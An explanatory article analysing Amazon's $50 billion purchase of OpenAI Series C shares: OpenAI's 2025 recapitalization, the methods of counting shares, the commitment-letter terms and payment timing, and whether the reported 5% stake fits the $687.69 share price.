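# Amazon's 5% stake in OpenAI and who owns the rest of the company

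## OpenAI's shares after the 2025 recapitalization

Amazon finished paying $50 billion for shares in OpenAI in late July 2026, according to an Amazon securities filing cited in PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The Financial Times put Amazon's stake at about 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. OpenAI has not published a full list of its owners, so outsiders cannot check that figure against an official one.

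A holder's percentage is the number of shares it has divided by the total number of shares. For a company on a stock exchange, both numbers are usually in public filings. OpenAI is private, it had no ordinary shareholders until 28 October 2025, and its total shares can be counted in more than one way. What 5% means therefore depends on what OpenAI's shares are and how they came to exist.

### Capped claims on profit, 2019 to 2025

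OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners and cannot sell shares or pay profits to investors. By 2019 its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and in March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it described as a "capped-profit" company. The subsidiary was a partnership that the nonprofit controlled as general partner. Investors and employees joined as limited partners with a claim on the profits, and each agreed in advance to a cap on the total it could receive. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Anything above the caps went to the nonprofit.

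A capped claim of this kind is not a fixed percentage of the total payout. Someone who invested $1 million with returns capped at 100 times that amount could collect at most $100 million. That would be 10% of the total if the partnership eventually paid out $1 billion, but 0.1% if it paid out $100 billion.

Microsoft was by far the largest early backer. It invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, as Quartz (2026) reported from the trial in Oakland, California, where Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's move toward profit. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that came out at the same trial. The memo gave Microsoft a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion on its $13 billion, which was the total it could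 expect to take out. That amount rose with inflation and, from 2025, by a further 20% a year until OpenAI had paid it in full.

The nonprofit had a much smaller target of its own. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk's side, put it at $6.08 billion, which is 100 times the $60.8 million at which the 2023 agreement valued the nonprofit's intellectual property. That was 2.2% of the $275 billion total for all the targets, while Microsoft's share was a third. Schizer used the comparison to suggest that the nonprofit had struck a poor bargain, but it leaves out the nonprofit's most valuable asset, the right to everything left over once OpenAI had met all the targets. How much that right was worth depended on how large OpenAI became and how far the 20% increases raised the point at which it took effect in the meantime.

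### What each side gave up and received

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization, which replaced one set of claims on the company with another. The chair of its board announced it that day in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). The for-profit subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. That power comes from a special class of stock, named "Class N" in the agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), and does not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake.

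The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who both reviewed the restructuring, could have stopped it, as could Microsoft, whose consent was required. OpenAI's first proposal would have removed the nonprofit from oversight of the business altogether, according to Delaware News (2025). The Japanese investor SoftBank had reportedly made $22.5 billion of funding conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

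Investors and employees exchanged their capped claims for stock with no cap. In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the aim as "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", as quoted in the newsletter Obsolete. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in place of its $92 billion target. Its rights to use OpenAI's technology and to take a share of OpenAI's revenue come from separate contracts, which continued in altered form. The Foundation gave up its right to everything above the caps in return for 26% of the stock and a warrant, which is a right to receive or buy more shares later on set terms.

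Microsoft's 27% stake is worth $92 billion when the whole company is worth about $340 billion, and OpenAI's valuation had already passed that level before the exchange. The old target would have kept rising each year, but only up to a limit that the stock doesn't have.

It is much harder to say whether the Foundation did well. Not For Private Gain, a group of former OpenAI staff and outside advocates who had campaigned against the restructuring, compared the nonprofit's holdings before and after it. According to 2023 press reports, the nonprofit originally had about 2% of the equity plus all profits above the caps. After the restructuring, it had 26% of the equity and a warrant of unspecified value. The group's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concludes that a full assessment is impossible because OpenAI has disclosed neither the details of the caps nor the economics of the warrant.

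If OpenAI had paid out $500 billion, its valuation at the time, on the 2023 terms, $225 billion would have remained for the nonprofit after $275 billion of targets. That is well above the $130 billion of stock it actually received. This rough estimate is too favorable to the old structure because it ignores the investors who arrived after 2023 and the 20% increases, and because investors would probably not have valued OpenAI at $500 billion if they had expected the caps to stay. The gap becomes far wider if OpenAI is worth much more. Obsolete works through a scenario, built on assumptions by the economist Anton Korinek, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit nearly all the rest. A 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before counting the warrant. The Foundation therefore exchanged a claim that paid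 off mainly if OpenAI became enormous for one that already had a large value in 2025.

### Counting shares: a company with ten of them

The statements that OpenAI and Microsoft made in October 2025 use some financial vocabulary, and a very small company is enough to explain it.

Amazon's shares in OpenAI are preferred stock, which its filing identifies as Series C (Amazon, 2026). Suppose a company has nine shares of common stock and one share of preferred stock, which belongs to an outside investor, Ana. If someone buys the company or it closes down, Ana gets her money back before the common holders get anything. The common holders divide whatever is left after the company has paid everyone with an earlier claim. Ana may also exchange her share for one share of common stock, and she would normally do so if the company listed on a stock exchange at a good price. Her "as-converted" stake treats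 her share as though she had already exchanged it, which gives her one share of ten, or 10%.

The company has also granted rights to two shares that don't exist yet. An employee has an option, which is a right to buy one new share at a fixed price, and a local charity has a warrant for another. A *fully diluted* count includes both, as if everybody had already used every right they hold, so the total is twelve shares. Ana still has one share, but it is 10% of the existing shares and 8.3% of the fully diluted total, which a newspaper would print as 8%.

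If we leave the promises aside, the next step is for a second investor, Ben, to buy two new shares at $10 each. Just before he pays, the company's ten existing shares are worth $100 at his price, which is the pre-money valuation. His $20 goes into the company and brings the post-money valuation to $120, spread over twelve shares. Ben owns two of the twelve, or 16.7%. Dividing his $20 by the pre-money $100 would give 20%, which is wrong because the $100 doesn't include his money.

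Ben's purchase reduces Ana's stake from 10% to 8.3%. This kind of drop, which happens when a company issues shares to someone else, is called dilution. The fully diluted figure above was also 8.3%, but this time her percentage has actually fallen. Her share is still worth $10, as it was before Ben bought his. If Ben had paid $15 a share, her percentage would still have fallen, but her share would be worth more.

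| How one counts | Total shares | Ana's one share |
|---|---|---|
| Before Ben, as-converted | 10 | 10% |
| Before Ben, fully diluted | 12 | 8.3% |
| After Ben, as-converted | 12 | 8.3% |
| After Ben, fully diluted | 14 | 7.1% |

### The percentages of October 2025

OpenAI's *Our structure* shows the company's ownership in three parts as of the recapitalization's closing. Microsoft (2025) published its own figure on the same day.

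| Holder | Percentage | Value | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | roughly 27% | about $135 billion | Microsoft's statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus the warrant | about $130 billion | OpenAI's statement |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | about $235 billion | Calculation: 47% of $500 billion |

Both companies' statements imply a total valuation of $500 billion, though neither gives one. Dividing $130 billion by 26% produces that figure, as does dividing $135 billion by 27%. Since "roughly 27%" could mean anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, Microsoft's figures alone would fit a valuation between $491 billion and $509 billion.

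Microsoft calculates its 27% on an "as-converted diluted" basis that includes all owners, among them employees, investors and the Foundation. This means Microsoft treated preferred shares as common and counted at least some shares that did not exist yet, though it does not list which ones. OpenAI gives no basis for its 26% figure, but its three percentages add up to exactly 100, which suggests that it used the same count as Microsoft for all three.

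That count almost certainly excludes the Foundation's warrant. OpenAI writes that the warrant "does not dilute existing holders today", and it would be hard to include anyway because the number of shares it will bring is not fixed. The Foundation receives shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it receives more shares the further the price is above that mark. A strict fully diluted count would need some number for these shares. The October percentages are therefore diluted, but not fully diluted in the sense of the example. If the Foundation ever receives shares under the warrant, every other holder's percentage will fall.

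The condition also depends on OpenAI's share price, not its total value. Obsolete describes the trigger as a tenfold rise in OpenAI's value, and mentions a report by The Information, a technology news site, that at $5 trillion the Foundation might receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But each time OpenAI sells new shares, its total value rises by the money that comes in, even if the share price stays the same. Ben's $20, for example, raised the value of the small company by a fifth without changing its share price. OpenAI's value could therefore pass $5 trillion before its share price reaches ten times the 2025 level.

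Microsoft also says its stake was 32.5% excluding OpenAI's recent funding rounds. Microsoft sold nothing, but its stake fell to 27% because others bought new shares. If the funding rounds account for the whole difference, those new shares made up about 17% of the enlarged company. But Microsoft calls the lower figure "as-converted diluted" and the higher one only "as-converted", so part of the gap could come from employee options and similar rights.

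Ownership of the 47% is the least clear, because OpenAI does not separate employees from investors or name anyone in the group. Public information about individual stakes comes largely from the Musk trial. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Kotova's *Secret billionaires, Altman's portfolio, and Mars* reports that Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, put his at $7 billion and that Altman has no direct stake. These values date from the spring of 2026, when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, so Brockman would own about 3.5% of the company and Sutskever about 0.8%.

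OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, its founding document filed in Delaware, allows it to issue up to 17.87 billion shares of common stock and 5.52 billion of preferred stock, the latter in several series, according to Donovan in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. (Since the certificate provides for more than one class of stock, OpenAI's remark that all holders now own "the same type of traditional stock" must refer to the end of the caps.) These numbers can't be used to calculate anyone's percentage stake, because they are the most that OpenAI may issue without amending the certificate, and companies usually authorize more shares than they issue. Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's October statement gives the number of shares OpenAI had issued.

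## What Amazon bought and when it paid

Amazon has disclosed how many OpenAI shares it agreed to buy. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a funding round that valued the company at $730 billion before the new investment, and in which Amazon would invest $50 billion and SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia $30 billion each, the technology news site GeekWire reported.

Amazon's $50 billion investment had two parts. Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion on 31 March 2026 as one of the investors in the round, if certain closing conditions were met. The other $35 billion fell under a separate contract, the commitment letter, which Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) summarizes. A Nevada subsidiary of Amazon was the buyer in both parts, and Amazon guaranteed the subsidiary's payments under the letter.

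The text of the letter, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), gives a number of shares for each part: 21,812,252 for the initial purchase and 50,895,254 for the commitment. That makes 72,707,506 shares of Series C preferred stock in all. The letter also puts the exact size of the commitment at $34,999,999,447.98, and dividing this by 50,895,254 gives a price of about $687.69 per share. At the same price, the initial 21.8 million shares cost almost exactly $15 billion, so Amazon paid one price throughout. (The commitment is $552.02 short of $35 billion because the letter does not allow fractions of a share.)

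### The right and the duty to buy

Until OpenAI listed on a stock exchange, Amazon could buy any or all of the 50.9 million commitment shares at any time by giving written notice. The purchase would normally close on the sixth business day after the notice, but OpenAI could delay it by up to 20 more business days for regulatory reasons.

Amazon would have to buy all the remaining shares if OpenAI met certain milestones or prepared to list in the United States. If OpenAI met the milestones, it had two business days to notify Amazon, and Amazon had to complete the purchase five business days after receiving the notice. Amazon removed the definition of the milestones from the public copy of the letter, so nobody outside the two companies can check what they were. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, allows a company to remove confidential terms that it considers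 immaterial, and Amazon used this rule even though meeting the milestones could trigger a $35 billion payment.

Amazon wrote in its own summary that it had to buy when OpenAI completed a listing, but the timetable in the letter starts earlier. A company that wants to list in the US files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the SEC, and can submit a confidential draft before publishing it. OpenAI had to notify Amazon after the confidential filing and at least six weeks before the expected listing. Amazon then had to pay four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI filed the S-1 publicly, whichever was later. On a normal timetable, OpenAI would have had the money before its shares began trading.

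Even then, Amazon did not have to pay unless several other conditions were met. On the day of each purchase, OpenAI could not be bankrupt or have a binding agreement to sell itself, and the necessary regulatory approvals had to be in place. Other conditions concerned commercial agreements and certain "Specified Events", and Amazon has kept the details of both confidential. All these conditions protected Amazon, which could waive them. Press summaries often do not distinguish them from the milestones, which obliged Amazon to pay. This causes much of the confusion over why the $35 billion came when it did.

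If either company had refused to complete a purchase, the other could have asked a Delaware court to order it to do so. Damages could not exceed the unpaid part of Amazon's commitment, except for intentional fraud or willful misconduct.

The commitment would expire on 31 December 2028 if Amazon had not bought all the shares by then. It could also expire earlier, for example if the companies' joint collaboration agreement, signed the same day, ended. Expiry would have freed Amazon from having to pay and OpenAI from having to sell at $687.69.

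### The price after a listing

If OpenAI had listed before all the conditions for Amazon's purchase were met, Amazon would have bought publicly traded common stock instead of preferred stock, but still at the Series C price. This could have happened if, for instance, a regulator was slow to approve the purchase. Under the letter, Amazon would have received the common stock that a certain number of preferred shares converted into at the listing. That number was Amazon's unpaid amount divided by $687.69.

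Suppose that Amazon had still owed the full $35 billion, that each preferred share converted into one common share, and that OpenAI's stock traded at $1,000 after the listing. The clause protected Amazon against a rise in the price, so Amazon would have received 50.9 million shares worth $50.9 billion for its $35 billion. The clause also protected OpenAI against a fall. If the stock had traded at $500, Amazon would still have paid $35 billion for the same number of shares, which would have been worth $25.4 billion.

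Amazon was in a better position before a listing because it could choose whether to buy or wait. If OpenAI became more valuable, Amazon could still buy at $687.69. If OpenAI lost value, Amazon could hold back unless a milestone or a planned listing forced it to buy. An option like this is usually worth more the longer its holder can wait, and paying early brought Amazon no extra shares. On price alone, Amazon had little reason to hurry, but it finished paying almost two and a half years before the deadline.

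### The three payments

Amazon's first-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), confirms that the company had invested the initial $15 billion by the end of March. The later amounts come from PYMNTS's description of Amazon's second-quarter report, filed on 31 July.

| When Amazon paid | Amount (disclosed by Amazon) | Series C shares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | $15.0 billion | 21.8 million (disclosed) | Initial purchase |
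| April to June 2026 | $13.7 billion | about 19.9 million (calculated) | Commitment letter |
| July 2026 | $21.3 billion | about 31.0 million (calculated) | Commitment letter |
| Total | $50.0 billion | 72.7 million (disclosed) | |

Amazon reported in its 31 July filing that it made the last payment after 30 June, so the purchase must have closed in July. In *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, 张 writes that the Financial Times reported OpenAI received the money in the last week of that month. 张 dates the newspaper's report to 1 August, while Insider Monkey dates it to 31 July. Amazon declined to comment on the size of its stake.

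### The contracts signed alongside

On the same day as the commitment letter, affiliates of Amazon and OpenAI signed a cloud computing contract and the joint collaboration agreement, which covers products. Neither company has published them, so their contents are known only from announcements and short descriptions in Amazon's filings.

The cloud contract is the larger deal. OpenAI already had a multiyear $38 billion agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power. The new contract added $100 billion over eight years, an average of $12.5 billion a year. The $138 billion total is almost three times what Amazon invested in OpenAI. Critics call this pattern, in which a supplier finances its own customer, circular financing. For comparison, at the end of March 2026 Amazon's customers had committed to buy about $364 billion of services, mostly from AWS,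 that Amazon had not yet delivered.

As part of the expansion, OpenAI committed to using about two gigawatts of computing capacity built on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip and a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's. A large nuclear plant produces about one gigawatt of power. Amazon says OpenAI's use of this capacity will begin to build up in 2027, when Amazon also expects to start delivering Trainium4, the next generation of the chip. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in an interview quoted by Amazon that Trainium gives OpenAI "30 to 40% better price performance", but he did not name the chip he was comparing it with.

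The $100 billion is not guaranteed. Amazon says in its first-quarter report that the contract includes obligations related to the performance of its chips, and that its revenue from long-term contracts depends on how much customers use and whether Amazon meets its obligations. It does not give the performance targets or explain what happens if the chips miss them.

In their joint announcement, Amazon and OpenAI described three ways in which Amazon would use or sell OpenAI's technology:

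- AWS became the only outside cloud company that may distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage teams of AI agents.
- The companies would develop a "Stateful Runtime Environment", a service for running AI agents that AWS customers would reach through Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models.
- OpenAI would help to develop customized models for Amazon's own consumer products.

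"Stateful" here means that the service keeps track of earlier work. An ordinary, stateless service handles each prompt separately. An agent that works on a task for several days needs a record of what it has done and which files and tools it has been using, and a stateful service stores that record.

Until Amazon had bought all its shares, the investment depended on the joint collaboration agreement. If that agreement had ended in May 2026, for example, Amazon would have lost both the right and the obligation to buy the remaining shares. The termination clause covers only purchases that have not yet taken place, so it has had no effect since July. Amazon keeps its 72.7 million shares even if the collaboration later fails.

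### Microsoft's objection

Until October 2025, OpenAI could hardly have signed such contracts with Amazon. Microsoft had a right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing needs, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going to another supplier. OpenAI also could not develop products jointly with other companies. Microsoft and OpenAI loosened both restrictions in the agreement that accompanied the recapitalization. In exchange, OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

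On the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Azure was still the exclusive cloud provider for stateless access to OpenAI's models. They added that collaborations like the Amazon deal "were always contemplated under our agreements", according to GeekWire.

Microsoft was apparently less relaxed in private. According to 张, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had considered legal action on the ground that OpenAI's partnership with Amazon might breach its own contract with OpenAI. 张 does not identify the clause, but it most likely concerned the boundary between stateless and stateful services, since an agent with a memory still has to send prompts to a model and receive answers. Microsoft could have argued that a stateful service on Amazon's cloud included the stateless service that only Azure was supposed to provide.

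Frontier may have been another source of trouble. GeekWire reported in February that the platform would keep running on Azure and that AWS would only distribute it. But the joint announcement lists Frontier among the products that OpenAI's new Trainium capacity at AWS is meant to support. Without the contracts, it is impossible to tell whether this was a real conflict or just loose wording.

OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in April 2026, and no lawsuit followed, according to an account of the Financial Times's reporting. The new contract ended Microsoft's nearly exclusive control over OpenAI's cloud services and allowed AWS and other providers to supply them. Microsoft kept its license to OpenAI's technology and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after the renegotiation, according to people familiar with the matter.

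### Why the $35 billion came early

In the first months after the deal, the usual explanation was that Amazon would pay the $35 billion only if OpenAI listed its shares or achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks. The Information had reported in February that the conditions could include these two events. *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (May 2026), by the financial filings analysis company Calcbench, cites the Financial Times for the AGI condition and concludes that Amazon would otherwise have to pay only $15 billion.

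That conclusion correctly describes what OpenAI could force Amazon to do. But it leaves out Amazon's right to buy the shares anyway, even though that right appears in the passage Calcbench quotes from Amazon's filing.

Altman's comments did not settle whether AGI was among the milestones. "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," he told CNBC in February. GeekWire took this as a sign that the letter had no AGI clause. But Altman was talking about agreements that end when OpenAI reaches AGI, as parts of Microsoft's once did. His remark is compatible with a clause that requires an investor to pay when OpenAI reaches AGI.

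Accounts differed again after Amazon paid. The Financial Times reported that Amazon went ahead even though OpenAI had neither listed nor achieved the technical breakthrough. The Information noted that Amazon had not explained its decision. Other writers assumed that OpenAI had met the requirements. Drecksler (2026), for example, writes in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* that Amazon's filing does not identify the milestones that released the money, which assumes that some milestone did.

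The letter's terms make that assumption unnecessary, and the pattern of payments is some evidence against it. Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares if OpenAI met the milestones or sent notice of a listing. In the second quarter it bought $13.7 billion worth and left $21.3 billion for later, as one would expect if it was using its right to buy whenever it liked. This isn't conclusive, because the letter also provides for partial purchases when the law allows Amazon to buy only some of the shares, and because Amazon removed a few words from the milestone clause.

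The July payment is harder to interpret. It covered everything that was left, so its size is equally consistent with a voluntary purchase and a compulsory one. The main evidence that it was voluntary is the Financial Times's report that OpenAI had not reached the milestone.

A listing almost certainly did not trigger either payment. OpenAI filed a confidential draft of its registration statement in June 2026, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026). From then on, it could have sent Amazon the notice described in the letter. But Amazon's deadline could not arrive until five business days after a public filing, and the Financial Times expected OpenAI to begin the listing process only in 2027, according to 环球网's *消息称亚马逊已完成对OpenAI的500亿美元注资* (2026).

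Amazon paid long before the deadline at the end of 2028, but in February the two companies had already said that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". That wording would be odd if the conditions were AGI or a listing with no fixed date. They more likely meant the conditions that protected Amazon, such as regulatory approvals and the confidential terms about commercial agreements.

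The dispute with Microsoft could have been one of those obstacles. Under the letter, a Specified Event can begin and later end, and OpenAI had to tell Amazon when either happened. A lawsuit or a serious threat of one would fit, and Amazon reportedly committed the full amount only after the April renegotiation had removed the threat. This is a guess, because Amazon kept the letter's definition of a Specified Event confidential.

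Amazon therefore most likely chose to buy the shares once the dispute with Microsoft was over. It gave up the option to wait, but it no longer risked losing the right to buy at $687.69 if the collaboration agreement ended. It also put cash into a loss-making customer that had promised to spend $138 billion on Amazon's cloud services.

### Conversion to common stock and the lock-up

Amazon cannot yet sell its OpenAI shares on a stock exchange because OpenAI is still private. Amazon said in its second-quarter report that its Series C shares will convert into common stock if OpenAI completes an initial public offering or another "liquidity event", a transaction that lets investors turn their shares into cash. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 summarizes the passage in *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*.

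Amazon will have 72.7 million common shares if each of its preferred shares converts into one, but the ratio could change. To protect investors, preferred stock often converts into more common shares if the company later sells stock at a lower price. If OpenAI issues shares that trigger such an adjustment, the commitment letter entitles Amazon to the same one as any other holder of Series C stock. A stock split would also change the number of shares, but not Amazon's percentage.

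Conversion has a cost for Amazon as well, because it gives up the preferred holder's priority over common stock if OpenAI later fails.

Amazon also expects a customary lock-up after an initial public offering, an agreement that bars existing shareholders from selling for a set period, often about six months, so that heavy selling does not push the price down. Securities law will continue to restrict Amazon's sales after the lock-up ends. Even if OpenAI's stock rises sharply on its first day of trading, Amazon will have to wait months to sell any shares on the market, and the price may be quite different by then.

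## What valuation a 5% stake implies

Amazon paid $50 billion for shares in a funding round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion. That makes its stake 5.87%, which rounds to 6%. If the same money bought exactly 5%, OpenAI would be worth $1 trillion at the price Amazon paid. Neither company has published a percentage, so the best way to choose between these figures is to count shares.

### From the price to the percentage

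In February 2026, investors had promised OpenAI $110 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, which implied a post-money valuation of $840 billion (GuruFocus, *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion at $730 Billion Valuation*). On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that the round had closed at $122 billion, with a post-money valuation of $852 billion.

Amazon's $50 billion and the $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank made up 90% of the $122 billion round, based on figures in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The other $12 billion came from Microsoft, many investment firms and, for the first time, individual investors. The individuals put in about $3 billion and were clients of three large banks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026).

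OpenAI sold this extra $12 billion of shares at the same price, which slightly reduced the percentage that Amazon's $50 billion represents, from 5.95% of $840 billion to 5.87% of $852 billion. Dividing the $50 billion by the pre-money valuation of $730 billion would wrongly give 6.85%.

The technology writer M.G. Siegler did this calculation months before the Financial Times reported the 5% stake. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) expected the round to value OpenAI at about $850 billion and estimated that Amazon's first $15 billion would buy roughly 1.8% of the company and the full $50 billion would buy 5.9%.

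Share counts give the same answer. Amazon's commitment letter with OpenAI implies a price of about $687.69 per share for Amazon's 72,707,506 shares. *OpenAI stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for private companies' shares, lists the same price and a total of 177,406,218 Series C shares. Multiplying the two gives $122 billion, so Forge's share count covers the whole round, including shares that investors had not yet paid for in March. Amazon's shares make up 41% of the Series C total.

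A much smaller purchase provides another check on the price. The fund manager ARK Invest bought 348,995 OpenAI shares for three of its funds, according to AllMind's *ARK Invest Doubles Down on AI Infrastructure with CoreWeave and OpenAI Stake*. It paid about $240 million, according to Stocktwits' *Cathie Wood Makes $240M Bet In OpenAI's Mammoth Fundraise As IPO Looms*, which again works out to $687.69 a share. Amazon therefore paid the same price as ARK. If Amazon had received only 5% of OpenAI for its $50 billion, it would have paid about $807 a share, which its contract rules out.

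At $687.69 a share, a valuation of $852 billion implies about 1.239 billion shares, and Amazon's 72.7 million shares are 5.87% of that total. The total is calculated because OpenAI has not published one. It counts each preferred share as one common share, the conversion ratio Forge lists.

### From the percentage to the price

Paying $50 billion for exactly 5% of OpenAI implies a valuation of $1 trillion. But a newspaper's 5% could be rounded from anything between 4.5% and 5.5%, which implies a valuation between about $909 billion and $1.11 trillion. Even the low end is $57 billion more than the valuation OpenAI announced.

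Amazon paid a fixed price for a known number of shares, so if its percentage is smaller, OpenAI must have more shares in total. The table shows how many more, with all figures calculated at the Series C price.

| Amazon's stake | Implied valuation | Total shares | Shares beyond the 1.239 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.87% | $852 billion | 1.239 billion | none |
| 5.5% | $909 billion | 1.322 billion | 83 million (7% more) |
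| 5.0% | $1 trillion | 1.454 billion | 215 million (17% more) |
| 4.5% | $1.11 trillion | 1.616 billion | 377 million (30% more) |

Amazon's 72.7 million shares at $687.69 each are worth $50 billion, whatever fraction of OpenAI they represent. If they were exactly 5% of the company, OpenAI would have 1.454 billion shares and a valuation of $1 trillion at that price. 张 puts the stake at about 5% and the valuation at about $852 billion in the same article. Multiplying those two figures gives $42.6 billion, which wrongly implies that the stake was worth $7.4 billion less than Amazon had just finished paying for it.

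A rise in OpenAI's value doesn't explain the lower percentage either. If the share price had doubled between February and July, Amazon's shares would have been worth $100 billion but would still have made up 5.87% of the company. Dividing the original $50 billion by a later, higher valuation would understate the stake.

That mistake could have produced the 5% only if the valuation used was at least $909 billion. Forge, which estimates OpenAI's share price partly from private trades, put it at about $722 in mid-July. At that price, 1.239 billion shares were worth $894 billion, and $50 billion is 5.6% of that, which still rounds to 6%.

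### Where the 5% figure comes from

The 5% figure comes from a single Financial Times report, published as Amazon's last payment became public. Insider Monkey quotes it as "roughly 5%", and 张's Chinese account also uses "about". *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 3 August 2026) gives "about a 5% stake" without naming a source. These articles are not independent estimates, so their agreement doesn't make the figure more reliable.

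None of them explains how the newspaper arrived at its number. A reporter may have heard it from someone who had seen OpenAI's share register, which would make it good evidence, or may have calculated it with a quick division. Amazon would not comment, and its February filing gives no percentage.

张's article gives OpenAI's valuation from March, which is weak evidence against a newer valuation of $1 trillion. If news of the 5% stake had included that figure, the article would probably have mentioned it.

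### New shares after March

OpenAI would dilute Amazon's stake by issuing new shares to employees, new investors or the owners of companies it buys. An employee selling existing shares to an investor would not change Amazon's stake, because the total number of shares stays the same.

OpenAI would have had to issue 215 million new shares between the end of March and the end of July for dilution alone to reduce the stake to 5.0%. The record-breaking Series C round had only 177 million. Reducing the stake to 5.5% would have taken 83 million new shares, worth $57 billion at the Series C price, which is more than the $41 billion the entire March 2025 round raised, according to Forge. A sale of either size would have been major news, and Forge's list of funding rounds, updated in October 2026, includes none after March.

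Ordinary growth in the share count is harder to rule out, but we can estimate its likely size from earlier rounds. Forge lists a share price of $306.86 and a valuation of $300 billion for March 2025, which implies 978 million shares. The pre-money valuation of $730 billion implies 1.062 billion shares by February 2026. The total therefore rose 8.6% in eleven months, though the recapitalization during that period may have changed what OpenAI counted.

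Another four months at that pace would add about 3%. Amazon's stake would fall from 5.87% to 5.7%, still well above the reported 5.0%.

In October, Forge put OpenAI's share price at $954.70 and its valuation at $1.18 trillion, which implies about 1.236 billion shares, almost exactly the March total. This is only weak evidence that the total hadn't changed, because Forge may have kept using the old one. It bases its valuations of funding rounds on companies' certificates of incorporation, which don't record every share that an employee receives.

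### Options, reserves and the warrant

The Financial Times or its source might also have used a fully diluted share count, while the $852 billion valuation left out employee options and similar rights. Both percentages could then be correct.

OpenAI's valuations seem to include at least some of these rights already. Microsoft calculated its 27% stake in October 2025 using a diluted share count, and its figures implied a valuation of $500 billion, the same as the headline figure. The headline valuation was therefore the share price multiplied by a diluted share count.

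OpenAI's share count before the 2026 round appears to be almost the same as in a December 2025 share sale. Forge lists that sale at $47.14 a share and a $500 billion valuation, which would mean 10.6 billion shares. That is about ten times too many, so the decimal point in the price is probably one place too far to the left. A price of $471.40 gives 1.061 billion shares, less than 0.1% below the pre-money count of 1.062 billion two months later.

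SoftBank's stake provides a rough check on the larger total. As Siegler notes, SoftBank has disclosed that it will have invested $64.6 billion for "approximately" 13% of OpenAI once it has paid for its part of the round. Its latest $30 billion buys 43.6 million Series C shares. If it paid the March 2025 round's price of $306.86 a share for all its earlier shares, the other $34.6 billion bought 112.8 million shares.

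Those 156.4 million shares are 12.6% of 1.239 billion, close to what SoftBank disclosed, but only 10.8% of 1.454 billion. SoftBank may have bought some of its earlier shares at other prices, but to own even 12.5% of the larger total, it would have had to pay an average of only about $250 a share for them. This test would miss any shares that SoftBank and OpenAI both left out of their counts.

One such group could be shares that OpenAI has set aside for future employees but not yet promised to anyone. Companies commonly keep a reserve like this, and investors don't always count it when they quote a valuation. If the $852 billion left out a reserve of 83 million shares, including it would lower Amazon's stake to 5.5%. After 3% of ordinary growth in the share count, a reserve of about 45 million would be enough. Neither reserve would be unusual for a company of OpenAI's size, but OpenAI hasn't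 disclosed one, so there is no direct evidence for this explanation.

The OpenAI Foundation's warrant is a poor explanation because it requires the share price to rise tenfold from its October 2025 level, and in February the price was only about one and a half times that level. Anyone who counted 215 million shares for the warrant would be guessing at an outcome many years away.

### Loose rounding

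The remaining explanation is that somebody described 5.87% as "about 5%". The figure rounds to 6%, but people often drop decimals instead of rounding, especially when they speak. A source could have correctly told a reporter that Amazon had "a bit over 5%", and the newspaper's "about 5%" would have changed the meaning very little.

This explanation fits the published numbers best because it is compatible with both a valuation of $852 billion and a price of $687.69, and it doesn't require a large unreported share sale. Ordinary growth in the number of shares probably contributed a little. If that growth had already reduced Amazon's stake to 5.7%, "about 5%" would be a slightly closer approximation.

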